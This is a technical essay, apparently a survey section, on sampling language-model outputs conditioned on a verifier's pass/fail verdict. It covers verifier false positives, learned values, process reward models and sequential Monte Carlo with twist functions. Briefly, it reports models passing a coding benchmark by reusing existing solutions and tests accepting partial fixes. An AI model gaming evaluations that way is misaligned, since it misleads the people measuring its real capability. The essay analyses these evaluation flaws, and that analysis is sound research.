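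Iyengar also measured the false positive rate of HumanEval's tests for 17 models. The tests accepted 1.5 percent of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B and 31 percent of those from GPT-4o. This is consistent with the earlier result that weaker models do worse, because Stroebl and colleagues plotted a different quantity, the share of accepted programs that are right. A strong model can have a high false positive rate and still do well on that measure because it writes few wrong programs. If a model is right 10 percent of the time and the tests accept 1.5 percent of its wrong programs, 88 percent of its accepted programs are right. If it is right 90 percent of the time and the tests accept 31 percent of its wrong programs, 97 percent are right. A verifier's error rates depend on the base model, so someone who changes the model has to measure them again.

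### Right answers with flawed reasoning

A check of the final answer accepts correct guesses as well as sound derivations. On a four-option question, blind guessing passes a quarter of the time. If a model reasons soundly on 1 percent of its attempts and guesses on the rest, only about 4 percent of its accepted responses are sound, even with a perfect answer key.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, had people check each step of solutions that reached the correct answer. A solution counted as flawed if it skipped essential steps, used faulty logic, miscalculated or misunderstood a concept. Minor slips that did not affect the answer did not count. Harder benchmarks had a larger share of flawed solutions. Drawing more samples raised accuracy but did not close the gap between the automatic and human scores. The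 study used only small sets of problems, and its Llama and Qwen models predate the current generation of long-reasoning systems.

Larger counts rely on automatic judges. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FAPO*, used a 32-billion-parameter model to examine solutions from three other models and found flawed reasoning behind 20 to 40 percent of the correct answers. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) puts the figure at 50 to 69 percent for three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using its own score for reasoning quality and a cut-off of 0.8. These percentages depend heavily on how strict the judge is. Ding and colleagues found that many models flag trivial matters such as an unsimplified fraction, and Wang and colleagues found that even GPT-4o was poor at spotting the real errors. The evidence supports little more than a rough estimate of some tens of percent for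 small and mid-sized models.

The link with difficulty is more consistent. Ding and colleagues found flawed solutions most often on problems the model seldom answered correctly. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) likewise reports that the reasoning behind correct answers was better on problems with a higher initial success rate. Both findings are consistent with Bayes' rule.

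Ding and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model with an answer check as the reward. Its accuracy rose steadily, while the share of its correct-answer solutions that were flawed stayed at about 30 percent. Conditioning on a correct answer would leave that share unchanged on each prompt, but an average over many prompts can't confirm that this happened. When they instead counted flawed solutions as failures, which changes the verifier and therefore the target, final accuracy on a competition benchmark was higher.

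Newer reasoning models also reach some correct answers by luck. *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation* (2026) tested this by keeping the first 90 percent of the reasoning in correct responses and having the model finish it again. Some of the new endings were wrong, so the reasoning that was kept had not settled the answer. Short responses were the least reliable.

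### Faulty tests in coding benchmarks

SWE-bench Pro gives a model a real software project to change, then runs tests on the result. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 of them. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final judgment that 200 were broken, or 27.4 percent of the public tasks. Experienced engineers, five to a task, found 249 broken, or 34.1 percent.

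Some tests reject working code because they enforce details that the prompt never specified. Vague or misleading prompts can have the same effect. Other tests cover too little of the requested feature and pass incomplete fixes. This low coverage was the main problem in 4.1 percent of tasks according to the agent review, and in 9.4 percent according to the engineers. The true share may be higher, because the filter drew partly on records of failed attempts, which are more likely to reveal a test that rejects good work than one that accepts bad work.

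These are percentages of tasks, not of responses, so they cannot serve as $t$ or $f$ in Bayes' rule, but they do affect how to interpret a high score. Frontier models had reached a pass rate of 80.3 percent. If 30 percent of the tasks are broken, a model with that score must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, either by guessing unstated requirements or by submitting partial fixes that the tests accepted.

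According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models were passing by reusing existing solutions instead of solving the problems. OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), on the grounds that SWE-bench Verified was increasingly contaminated, meaning its problems or solutions had ended up in training data. OpenAI has now withdrawn that recommendation.

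Some test suites are stronger. Iyengar ran 80,403 programs from a competitive programming benchmark and found that its public tests rarely accepted a wrong program.

### Which checks can run at deployment

A proof checker needs only a formal statement and a proof, so it can run whenever someone asks for a proof. Stroebl and colleagues class it as an oracle, a verifier without false positives. The remaining risk is that the formal statement doesn't match the intended theorem. Wang and colleagues point out that translating ordinary mathematics into a formal language is still difficult. If the translation is wrong, the checker will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

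A test suite can also run at deployment if someone has written one, but it may not be the suite that defines success. *Test-Time Self-Play* (2026) separates the two on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, where a program counts as correct only if it passes both the public and the private tests. A sampler that can run only the public tests conditions on passing those.

Mathematics problems used for training and benchmarks come with answer keys, but a user who already had the answer would have little reason to ask. This creates a practical difference between two routes to the success-conditioned model that the derivation treats as equivalent. Reinforcement learning needs the key only during training. A method that conditions at generation time has to check answers to every new prompt. If it relies on an answer key, it can produce training data or show what the base model is capable of, but it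 cannot answer questions whose answers are not already known.

### What a learned score does to the target

Samplers replace the answer key with a learned score, such as a reward model's output or a rating from another language model. In *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability*, Giannone, Eyceoz and colleagues (2026) note that particle methods, which extend several partial responses in parallel, typically rely on a process reward model, a network that scores partial solutions. They describe such models as overconfident on long, unfamiliar responses and instead use the base model's uncertainty about its next tokens. With either signal, the sampler is no longer guided by the success check.

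The simplest way to use a score is to accept every response above a threshold. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, prove that the small-$\beta$ limit is then the base model conditioned on a score above the threshold. The total variation distance between that distribution and the base model conditioned on a correct answer follows from the definitions:

$$\mathrm{TV} = 1 - \min(\text{precision},\, t).$$

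If a score accepts every correct response but only 9 percent of the responses it accepts are correct, the distance is 0.91. If a score accepts no wrong responses but misses 60 percent of the correct ones, the distance is 0.6.

Language models acting as judges can be much less accurate than an answer key. In Iyengar's data from the MATH-500 benchmark, a randomly chosen judge out of eight accepted 93 percent of correct answers and 51 percent of wrong ones, so acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by only 1.8. Conditioning on acceptance would raise a base model that is right 10 percent of the time to 17 percent. Taking a majority of nine such calls raised both acceptance rates slightly and barely changed the result, because a third of the wrong answers passed at least six of the eight judges. Extra calls did help on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

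Other samplers weight each response by its score instead of applying a threshold. Even with a well-calibrated score, this is not equivalent to conditioning on success. Suppose the base model is right 10 percent of the time. A fifth of its responses score 0.5, and half of those are right, while the rest score 0 and are all wrong. Each score matches the chance that a response with that score is right, but the weighted distribution is still wrong half the time. A calibrated score recovers the success-conditioned model only if it is 1 for every right response and 0 for every wrong one.

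Extra computation can bring a sampler closer to the distribution its score defines, but it does not bring that distribution closer to the success-conditioned model. To claim that a sampler draws from that model, we therefore need evidence about the score's errors on the prompts in question, as well as about the sampler. Small trials may not provide this evidence. Dorner and colleagues found judges that gave almost the same accuracy on a school mathematics problem with up to three samples but very different accuracy with more. As the threshold gets stricter or the search wider, the result depends more on the few highest-scoring responses, where the score's mistakes can be concentrated. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* warns that when a sampler scores unfinished responses, small errors can grow as generation proceeds.

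## Using the chance of eventual success to choose each step

Drawing responses until one passes wastes every failed response. If the chance of eventual success were known at each point in a response, a sampler could generate a response from the success-conditioned model in a single left-to-right pass.

### The next-step rule

A *prefix* $h$ is a partial response. Its *prefix value* $V(h)$ is the probability that the base model, continuing from $h$, completes a response that the verifier accepts. The empty prefix has value $p$, and the value of a complete response is its verdict, 0 or 1. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026), where the verdict is whether a response is safe, points out that $V$ can be viewed as the output of a binary classifier that predicts the verdict from the prefix.

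Let $a$ be a possible next step, either a token or a whole line of reasoning, and let $ha$ be the prefix with that step added. Starting from $h$, the base model takes step $a$ and then succeeds with probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid h)\,V(ha)$. Dividing by the total chance of success from $h$ gives the conditioned model's probability for the step:

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}^{+}(a \mid h) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid h)\,\frac{V(ha)}{V(h)}.$$

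*Reject, Resample, Repeat* (Golowich, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the same rule for any nonnegative reward. The probabilities sum to 1 because $V(h)$ is the average of $V(ha)$ over the base model's next steps. The product of the ratios along a complete response $y$ simplifies to $V(y)/V(\text{empty}) = v(y)/p$. The response therefore has probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/p$ if it passes and zero if it fails, the same as under the conditioned model.

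Suppose the first step of a response has two branches. The base model takes branch A with probability 0.9 and branch B with probability 0.1. It then succeeds 10 percent of the time from A and 90 percent of the time from B. The probability of taking A and succeeding is $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$, and the probability of taking B and succeeding is $0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.09$. The total probability of success is $p = 0.18$, so the conditioned model takes each branch half the time.

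Half of the base model's successes begin with A, so a sampler that always takes B is at a total variation distance of at least 0.5 from the conditioned model, however often it passes. Using the rule for only the first step, and the base model after that, raises the chance of passing from 0.18 to 0.5. The rest of the improvement comes from using the rule in the later steps, where it selects the few continuations of A that work.

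A program can weight every token in the vocabulary, but it cannot list every possible line of reasoning. It can instead draw several candidate steps from the base model and choose among them with probability proportional to $V$. In the two-branch case, this gives B 27 percent of the time with four candidates and 46 percent with 30, approaching 50 percent as the number grows. Keeping the highest-valued of 30 candidates instead gives B 96 percent of the time. Drawing one step at a time and accepting it with probability $V(ha)$ is exact. This takes $1/V(h)$ draws on average, or 5.6 in this case, but each rejection discards only one step instead of a complete response.

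### The rule at a fixed KL strength

At a fixed $\beta$, the optimal policy multiplies the base probability of a response by $e^{v/\beta}$ and rescales. The average of that factor over the base model's continuations of $h$ is

$$W_\beta(h) = 1 - V(h) + V(h)\,e^{1/\beta} = 1 + \big(e^{1/\beta} - 1\big)\,V(h).$$

Replacing $V$ with $W_\beta$ in the next-step rule gives the optimal policy $\pi^*$. For the empty prefix, $W_\beta$ is the normalizing constant $Z$ from that policy's derivation. *Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the result for any reward in logarithmic form, in which $\beta \log W_\beta(h)$ is the highest expected penalized reward that any policy can achieve from $h$ onward.

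Because of the 1 in the formula, how strongly $V$ guides the policy depends on its size. When $V$ is far above $e^{-1/\beta}$ for every candidate step, the 1 hardly matters and the rule is nearly the same as conditioning on success. When $V$ is far below $e^{-1/\beta}$ for every step, each factor is close to 1 and the policy stays close to the base model. The table shows the probability of branch B, first with the values above and then with both values divided by 100,000.

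| | $V$ = 0.1 and 0.9 | $V$ = 0.000001 and 0.000009 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| $\beta = 1$ | 0.194 | 0.100 |
| $\beta = 0.5$ | 0.314 | 0.100 |
| $\beta = 0.1$ | 0.500 | 0.115 |
| $\beta = 0.05$ | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Conditioned on success | 0.500 | 0.500 |

The conditioned model is the same in both columns because it depends only on the ratio of the values. At $\beta = 0.1$, however, a ninefold difference in the chance of success barely affects the optimal policy's choices on the harder prompt. The policy generates text much as the base model does unless it reaches a prefix with a value well above 0.000045, and from there the guidance becomes strong.

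### Learning the value from pass-or-fail outcomes

Computing $V(h)$ exactly requires summing over every continuation of $h$. A program could estimate it by having the base model finish $h$ many times, but doing this for every candidate at every step could easily take more computation than rejection sampling. The usual solution is to train a network $\hat V$ in advance.

The simplest training data are complete responses from the base model. Each prefix gets the label $v = 1$ if its response passed and $v = 0$ if it failed, and the network learns to predict the label. FUDGE (Yang and Klein, 2021) uses the binary cross-entropy loss, $-v \log \hat V - (1-v)\log(1-\hat V)$. One version of Controlled Decoding (Mudgal et al., 2023) uses the squared error, $(v - \hat V)^2$. For a given prefix, the average of either loss is lowest when $\hat V$ equals the share of continuations that pass, so both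 losses give the same $\hat V$ with unlimited data and a flexible enough network.

Cross-entropy and squared error give somewhat different results when data is limited. Zhou and colleagues trained value networks with 1 billion parameters to guide Llama models with 8 billion. On their validation problems from MATH, a dataset of competition mathematics, they got 67.4 percent accuracy with cross-entropy and 65.4 percent with squared error. Labelling every prefix of a continuation worked better than labelling only one, which gave 64.5 percent, even though labels from the same response are not independent.

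The labels are valid wherever the prefix came from, as long as the base model writes the continuation. Q♯ therefore has the guided model write the beginning of a response and the base model finish it. The network then trains on the kind of prefix it will be given in use, which may be rare in ordinary base-model output. A second round of this raised accuracy by about one point.

Another approach uses the fact that $V(h)$ is the average of $V(ha)$ over next steps $a$. The program adjusts $\hat V(h)$ toward that average, computed from the network's own current outputs, and ties $\hat V$ to the verdict at the end of the response. A constant $\hat V$ also satisfies the averaging condition, so all the information about success comes from the final verdict and reaches earlier steps through the estimates at later ones. An error in $\hat V$ late in the response therefore distorts the targets for every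 step before it. Zhou and colleagues avoid this approach because the targets change as the network learns, which makes training unstable. Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, note that this approach controls the mismatch in $\hat V$ between one step and the next, while fitting final outcomes controls the distance between $\hat V$ and the true value.

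*Contrastive twist learning* comes from Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*. A twist function is a score on prefixes that steers a sampler, and the best one for this target is proportional to $V$. Let $\sigma_t(h) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(h)V(h)/p$ be the conditioned model's distribution over prefixes of length $t$. A network $V_\theta$ implies its own version, $\pi_t^\theta(h) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(h)V_\theta(h)$. The loss is the forward KL divergence between the two, summed over lengths:

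$$L(\theta) = \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\sigma_t \,\|\, \pi_t^\theta\big).$$

Only $\log V_\theta$ and the logarithm of the normalizing constant of $\pi_t^\theta$ depend on $\theta$. The gradient of the latter is the average of $\nabla_\theta \log V_\theta$ under $\pi_t^\theta$, so gradient descent moves the parameters in the direction

$$-\nabla_\theta L = \sum_t \Big( \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \sigma_t}\big[\nabla_\theta \log V_\theta(h)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \pi_t^\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log V_\theta(h)\big] \Big).$$

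The first average raises the scores of prefixes from successful responses, and the second lowers the scores of prefixes that are likely under the network's current distribution. The two averages cancel when the distributions match. Forward KL suits this purpose because it heavily penalizes a network that gives a low score to a prefix with a real chance of success.

A 0/1 verifier makes the first average easy to estimate, because accepted responses from the base model are exact samples from the conditioned model, and cutting them at length $t$ gives exact samples from $\sigma_t$. For the second average, the program can weight prefixes from the base model by $V_\theta$. Suppose 4 of 80 responses to a problem pass and the network starts by giving every prefix the same score. The update then raises the scores of each passing response's prefixes with weight $1/4 - 1/80 = 0.2375$ and lowers those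 of each failing response's prefixes with weight $1/80 = 0.0125$.

Feng, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, used this loss with a value at the end of each reasoning step. Their printed formula weights the second average by $V_\theta(ha)/V_\theta(h)$ instead of $V_\theta(ha)$. That weight would be correct for prefixes resampled at the previous step, but they sampled theirs directly from the base model, so the true $V$ does not generally solve the printed equations.

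The contrastive loss determines $V_\theta$ only up to a constant factor for each prompt and length, since normalizing $\pi_t^\theta$ removes the factor. The next-step rule for the conditioned model does not need this factor, but the rule at a fixed $\beta$ does, because rescaling $V$ changes the ratios of $1 + (e^{1/\beta}-1)V$. A network trained as a classifier estimates the probability of success itself, so it works for any $\beta$ without retraining.

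### Small values and scarce successes

The next-step rule uses ratios, so relative error is what matters. Suppose branches A and B have values of 0.001 and 0.009, and a network outputs 0.005 for both. Each estimate is off by only 0.004, but the sampler now takes B 10 percent of the time, as the base model does, instead of 50 percent.

The usual losses penalize such errors very little. When $V$ is small and $\hat V$ is off by a small fraction $\delta$ of it, the squared error rises above its minimum by $V^2\delta^2$ and the cross-entropy by about $V\delta^2/2$. Both increases shrink with $V$, but the increase in squared error shrinks faster, which is a reason to prefer cross-entropy on hard prompts. SIXO, from Lawson and colleagues in 2022, avoids small targets by training a classifier to distinguish prefixes of successful responses from ordinary base-model prefixes. With equal numbers of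 each, the classifier's odds estimate $V/p$, which averages 1 over the base model's prefixes however hard the prompt is.

Theoretical work also measures error in relative terms. Golowich and colleagues use either the largest ratio between $V$ and $\hat V$ or the chi-square divergence, an average based on the ratio of the two prefix distributions. Setting $\hat V$ to zero on a prefix that can still succeed makes either measure infinite. This is appropriate because a sampler guided by that estimate never produces the solutions that begin with that prefix. Milder errors matter too, since Zhu and Lu prove that a single guided pass cannot reach arbitrary accuracy unless $\hat V$ is perfect.

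Reducing the relative error of an estimate requires more successes, which are rare on hard prompts. Estimating a value of 0.5 with a standard error of 10 percent of that value takes about 100 continuations, while a value of 0.001 takes about 100,000 for the same relative error. The guarantee for Q♯ depends on difficulty in a similar way, through the standard deviation of $e^{v/\beta}$ divided by its mean. For small $\beta$, this ratio approaches $\sqrt{(1-V)/V}$, which is 1 at $V = 0.5$ and about 32 at $V = 0.001$.

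The contrastive loss needs at least one success per problem, because its first average is otherwise undefined. Feng and colleagues skip every problem on which the sampled responses all pass or all fail. With 80 responses, a problem with $p = 0.01$ has no success 45 percent of the time, and one with $p = 0.001$ has none 92 percent of the time. The problems where guidance is most needed therefore provide the least data for training it, and the network has to generalize from easier ones.

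A partly trained network can help find more successes. If the guided model reaches a prefix with a value of 0.3 on a problem where $p = 0.001$, the base model will complete that prefix correctly about three times in ten. Zhao and colleagues also draw complete responses with the current sampler and weight them by the true verdict. Neither technique helps until the network has learned something that carries over to the problem.

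### What process reward models estimate

Golowich and colleagues treat a process reward model (PRM) as an approximation to $V$, but how well a given PRM approximates $V$ depends on its training labels.

Some PRMs learn from rollouts, as in the Math-Shepherd dataset, where a language model continued partial solutions several times and the labels record whether it reached the right answer. This estimates $V$ for the model that wrote the continuations, which may not be the base model. Suppose a stronger model succeeds 80 percent of the time from branch A and 95 percent from branch B. Using its values to guide the weaker base model gives B a probability of 0.12 instead of the correct 0.5. In an experiment on MATH problems, Feng and colleagues found that a PRM trained on Math-Shepherd guided their sampler less well than values learned from their own generator.

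Other PRMs learn from human judgments of whether each step is correct, as in the PRM800K dataset. Feng and colleagues formalize these labels with two axioms: a solution's answer is right if every step is correct, and wrong if any step is incorrect. They prove that a step is then correct exactly when some continuation can still succeed. The label is 1 if $V > 0$ and 0 if $V = 0$, so it does not distinguish a 0.1 percent chance of success from a 90 percent one. In the two-branch case, both branches get a 1, and the sampler goes back to taking A nine times in ten.

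Real solutions break both axioms to some extent, because models sometimes correct their mistakes and errors sometimes cancel. A trained PRM also outputs a graded score, which may track $V$ better than the labels do. Even so, Feng and colleagues found that steering generation with a PRM trained on PRM800K did not improve performance. They attribute this to missing information about how likely the generator is to finish correctly.

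Locally constrained decoding has a similar limitation. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* describes it as the dominant method when a program can check a constraint on unfinished text. With a formal grammar, for example, the sampler can rule out every token that makes a valid ending impossible. This doesn't change the relative probabilities of the remaining tokens, so the method also depends only on whether $V$ is positive, not on how large it is.

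To rank or weight complete solutions, users often combine the PRM's step scores by taking their minimum or product. Both recover the verdict if the scores are step-correctness labels that satisfy the axioms, but neither does if the scores are values. For example, a correct solution with values 0.2, 0.5 and 1 has a verdict of 1, but a minimum of 0.2 and a product of 0.1. The product also favours short solutions, since five steps at 0.9 give 0.59 and ten give 0.35. Multiplying the ratios $V(ha)/V(h)$ does work, since the intermediate values cancel to leave $v/p$.

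Feng and colleagues' results fit this analysis. For scores that estimate values, using only the last score gave the best accuracy, the minimum came second, and the product did badly. For the PRM trained on human labels, the minimum was best and the product was close behind.

### Carrying graded-reward methods over to a 0/1 verifier

Many guided decoding methods were designed for graded rewards, such as a learned preference score. The theory of Q♯ applies unchanged to 0/1 rewards. For a graded reward, its network has to learn the whole distribution of future rewards, because $W_\beta$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$, which the mean reward does not determine. With a 0/1 reward, that distribution has a single parameter, $V$, so a binary classifier is enough.

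Controlled decoding learns the right quantity, $V(ha)$, but multiplies the base probability of a step by $e^{V(ha)/\beta}$. This puts the mean reward in the exponent, whereas the exact rule averages the exponential. In the two-branch case with $\beta = 0.1$, controlled decoding chooses B 99.7 percent of the time instead of 50 percent. Multiplying by $1 + (e^{1/\beta}-1)V(ha)$ instead gives the exact rule, and multiplying by $V(ha)$ alone gives the conditioned model. Neither change requires retraining if the network estimates $V$ as a probability.

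Zhou and colleagues prove that controlled decoding can also lose reward, but their counterexample relies on a graded reward. One branch always earns 0.1, while the other earns 1 with probability 0.05 and otherwise nothing. As $\beta$ goes to zero, controlled decoding always takes the first branch and never earns more than 0.1. This loss cannot happen with a 0/1 reward and exact values. $V(h)$ is an average over the values of the next steps, so at least one step has a value no lower than $V(h)$, and always taking the highest-valued step never lowers the value. The value starts at $p > 0$ and must end at 0 or 1, so it ends at 1.

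With a binary reward, the small-$\beta$ limit of controlled decoding always passes. But unless there are ties, it gives the same response to a given prompt every time, so its KL divergence from the base model is usually higher than the conditioned model's.

The experiments show a similar pattern. With Llama 3.1 8B on MATH problems, Zhou and colleagues measured 43.9 percent accuracy for the base model, 45.3 percent for controlled decoding at a KL divergence of 26.8, and 46.7 percent for Q♯ at a divergence of 8.69. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, Llama 3 8B's accuracy rose from 69.1 percent to 77.8 percent with controlled decoding and 78.4 percent with Q♯, at divergences of 6.39 and 2.65 respectively.

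These scores also show how far the learned values were from exact. At the $\beta = 0.1$ used for Q♯, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of success by 22,000, so it would solve a problem with $p = 0.01$ more than 99 percent of the time. The most common answer among eight base-model responses was right on 57.0 percent of the MATH problems. Exact guidance would have solved nearly all of those on a single attempt, but Q♯ solved 46.7 percent of all the problems. The proof that Q♯ converges assumes enough data and a network class that contains the true reward distribution, so it does not rule out a gap of this size.

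Training losses that compare logarithms need a change to handle failed responses. One of the losses in Zhao and colleagues' comparison matches the logarithm of the score at the end of a response to the logarithm of the reward factor. A failed response has a reward factor of zero, whose logarithm is minus infinity. Replacing the zero with $e^{-1/\beta}$ makes the logarithm finite, but it also changes the target from the success-conditioned model to the optimal policy at KL strength $\beta$. The contrastive loss doesn't need this replacement, because failed responses have zero weight in its first average.

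Methods that apply the reward itself to unfinished text are the hardest to transfer, because an answer check, unlike a preference model, cannot score a partial response. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (Quamar, Areeb et al., 2025) generates text in fixed-size blocks and starts from a target that multiplies the base probability of each block by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the score of the text so far. For mathematics, $r$ is a PRM's score. Even if that score equalled $V$, the target would have the same flaw as controlled decoding. The algorithm then keeps the highest-scoring candidate for each block, which moves it further from the conditioned model.

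This method can still find good answers. With Mistral-7B on GSM8K, Quamar and colleagues report a win rate of 77.2 percent, compared with 53.7 percent for drawing 30 complete responses and keeping the best, using the same computing budget. With the weaker Pythia-6.9B, the method did slightly worse than that baseline, at 19.1 percent compared with 21.7 percent.

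## Sampling with sequential Monte Carlo and twist functions

A single guided pass cannot correct the errors that a learned $\hat V$ introduces into the response. Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) also uses $\hat V$ as a guide, but it extends many partial responses in parallel and records how much the guidance has distorted their distribution. It can then correct for the distortion once the verifier has checked the complete responses. SMC combines two older methods, rejection sampling and importance sampling.

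### Rejection and importance sampling

Drawing from the base model until the verifier accepts a response, which takes $1/p$ draws on average, is the simplest form of *rejection sampling*. A more general version draws from any *proposal* $q$, meaning a distribution that is easy to sample from, and accepts a response $y$ with probability

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,v(y)}{M\,q(y)},$$

where $M$ is at least as large as the highest value of $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)v(y)/q(y)$. This takes $M/p$ draws on average. When $q$ is the base model, $M = 1$ works and the rule is simply to accept whatever passes. With any other proposal, as Zhao and colleagues point out, exact sampling requires an estimate of $M$.

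A proposal that passes more often than the base model can still be less efficient for sampling from the conditioned model. In the two-branch case from the previous section, the base model takes A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1, and their values are 0.1 and 0.9. A proposal that takes each branch half the time and then follows the base model passes 50 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for the base model. But its successes come from B nine times as often as from A, while the conditioned model divides them equally. Rejection sampling therefore has to discard eight of every nine successes from B, so it needs an average of 10 draws per accepted response, compared with 5.6 for the base model.

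Importance sampling makes a fixed number of draws $N$, keeps them all and gives each one a weight,

$$w(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,v(y)}{q(y)}.$$

The average weight is an unbiased estimate of $p$. To return a single response, the sampler picks one of the $N$ with probability proportional to its weight. With the proposal above, a success from A has weight 1.8 and a success from B has weight 0.2, which corrects for the proposal sampling B too often.

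When the base model is the proposal, each response has weight 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails, so the sampler picks at random among the responses that pass. If at least one passes, the result is an exact sample from the conditioned model. If none passes, the sampler has nothing to return.

The number of draws this method needs grows exponentially with the KL divergence of the target from the proposal, according to a theorem cited in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which uses SMC to sample from combinations of several models. When the proposal is the base model, the divergence is $-\log p$ and its exponential is $1/p$, which is also the average number of draws rejection sampling needs. A poor proposal becomes much worse for long responses because mismatches accumulate across steps. If the steps are independent and each one multiplies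 the mean squared weight by 1.2 while leaving the mean at 1, then after 50 steps the mean squared weight is about 9,100 and a few draws carry almost all the weight.

### Why a verdict at the end is not enough

SMC divides generation into steps, which can be tokens or lines of reasoning. It maintains $N$ partial responses, called *particles*. At each step it extends every particle, assigns weights, and *resamples*, which means replacing the particles with copies drawn in proportion to their weights. Particles with high weights may be copied several times, and those with low weights tend to disappear.

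Statisticians developed sequential Monte Carlo for problems in which evidence arrives gradually, such as tracking a moving object from noisy measurements. Each new measurement makes some particles more plausible than others. A verifier, however, scores only complete responses. If the base model is the proposal, all particles have equal weights until the last step, so resampling before then cannot favor the ones more likely to succeed.

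With $p = 0.01$ and 32 particles, the probability that every particle fails is $0.99^{32}$, or about 72 percent, which is no better than drawing 32 independent responses. Resampling along the way can do harm. If the sampler makes 32 independent draws from 32 equally weighted particles, it omits any given particle 36 percent of the time and replaces it with a duplicate of another, which copies any mistakes that other particle contains.

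Information halfway through would let the sampler find successes much more often. Suppose a success requires clearing two hurdles, and the base model clears each one 10 percent of the time, so that $p$ is again 0.01. A sampler that can identify which particles have cleared the first hurdle replaces all the others with copies of those. At least one of 32 particles clears the first hurdle 97 percent of the time. When that happens, the chance that at least one of the 32 resulting particles clears the second is also 97 percent. With the same number of particles, the sampler finds a success in 93 percent of runs instead of 28 percent.

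### Twist functions

A *twist function* $\psi_t$ supplies the missing information. It gives every prefix of length $t$ a score of zero or more, and so defines an intermediate target for SMC to aim at,

$$\pi_t(h) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(h)\,\psi_t(h).$$

The empty prefix has score $\psi_0 = 1$, and for complete responses the verdict $v$ takes the place of the twist, so the final target is the success-conditioned model. The algorithm works as follows:

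1. For each particle $h$, draw a next step $a$ from the proposal $q(a \mid h)$.
2. Give the extended particle the weight
$$w_t = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid h)}{q(a \mid h)} \cdot \frac{\psi_t(ha)}{\psi_{t-1}(h)}.$$
3. Resample $N$ particles in proportion to $w_t$ and return to step 1.
4. At the last step, run the verifier, use $v(y)$ in place of $\psi_t(ha)$ in the weight, and return one response with probability proportional to its weight.

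Suppose four particles have taken their first step from the prompt, with the base model as the proposal and the exact value as the twist. Their prefix values are 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4. The proposal cancels in the weight and $\psi_0$ is 1, so the weights equal these values. Since the weights sum to 1, the expected number of copies of each particle is four times its weight, which gives 0.4, 0.4, 1.6 and 1.6. Resampling raises the particles' average chance of success from 0.25 to an expected 0.34. If the base model then completes all four responses, the chance that at least one passes is 81 percent, compared with 71 percent without resampling.

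The expected copies leave open how to round to whole numbers. Gerber, Chopin and Whiteley (2017), in *Negative association, ordering and convergence of resampling methods*, compare several schemes that all give the right number of copies on average:

- Multinomial resampling makes four independent draws. A given particle with value 0.4 disappears 13 percent of the time.
- Stratified resampling lays the weights end to end along a line, cuts the line into four equal parts and draws one point in each. With the particles in the order above, both of the stronger ones always survive.
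- Systematic resampling uses the same random offset in every part, so a particle with 1.6 expected copies gets either one or two.

Stratified resampling never has a higher variance than multinomial resampling. Systematic resampling is popular and takes little compute, but Gerber and colleagues show that for some orderings of the particles, its error does not vanish as the number of particles grows. They also give a scheme that converges for any ordering and, like systematic resampling, copies each particle its expected number of times, rounded up or down.

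Dividing by $\psi_{t-1}(h)$ matters from the second step onwards. Suppose one particle's value falls from 0.4 to 0.2 while another's rises from 0.1 to 0.2. Their values are now equal, but the first gets a weight of 0.5 and the second a weight of 2. These weights cancel the four-to-one advantage that earlier weights gave the first particle.

The twists cancel over any complete response, as the values do in the next-step rule, so the product of the weights is the same as in importance sampling. If a sampler weights particles by the raw score $\hat V(ha)$ at every step, the scores don't cancel, so its target is the base model times the product of all the scores. If two successful responses are equally probable under the base model, one with intermediate scores of 0.9 and 0.9 would be about three times as likely under this target as one with 0.5 and 0.5.

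Using the verifier at the last step is also essential. Feng and colleagues have no answer key for new problems, so they use their learned value there instead. Their final target is the base model weighted by that learned value, including any errors in it.

### The estimate of $p$ and the response that comes back

SMC gives an estimate of the success probability as a by-product. It is the product over steps of the average weight,

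$$\hat p = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_t^{i}.$$

In the case with two hurdles, suppose 3 of 32 particles clear the first and 4 of 32 clear the second. With exact values as twists, the average weights are 0.0094 and 1.25. Their product is 0.0117, the same as the product of the two observed success rates, $3/32 \times 4/32$.

The average of $\hat p$ over many runs is exactly $p$, however bad the twists are. This follows from tracking the ratio $V(h)/\psi_t(h)$ of each particle's true value to its twist. When the sampler extends a particle, its weight times its new ratio equals the old ratio on average, because the proposal and the new twist cancel and $V(h)$ is the average of $V(ha)$ over the base model's next steps. When the sampler resamples, particle $i$ gets $N w^i / \sum_j w^j$ copies on average. Multiplying this by the average weight, which is a factor in $\hat p$, gives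 $w^i$. So the running product of average weights times the average ratio has the same expectation at every stage. It starts at $V(\text{empty})/\psi_0 = p$ and ends at $\hat p$.

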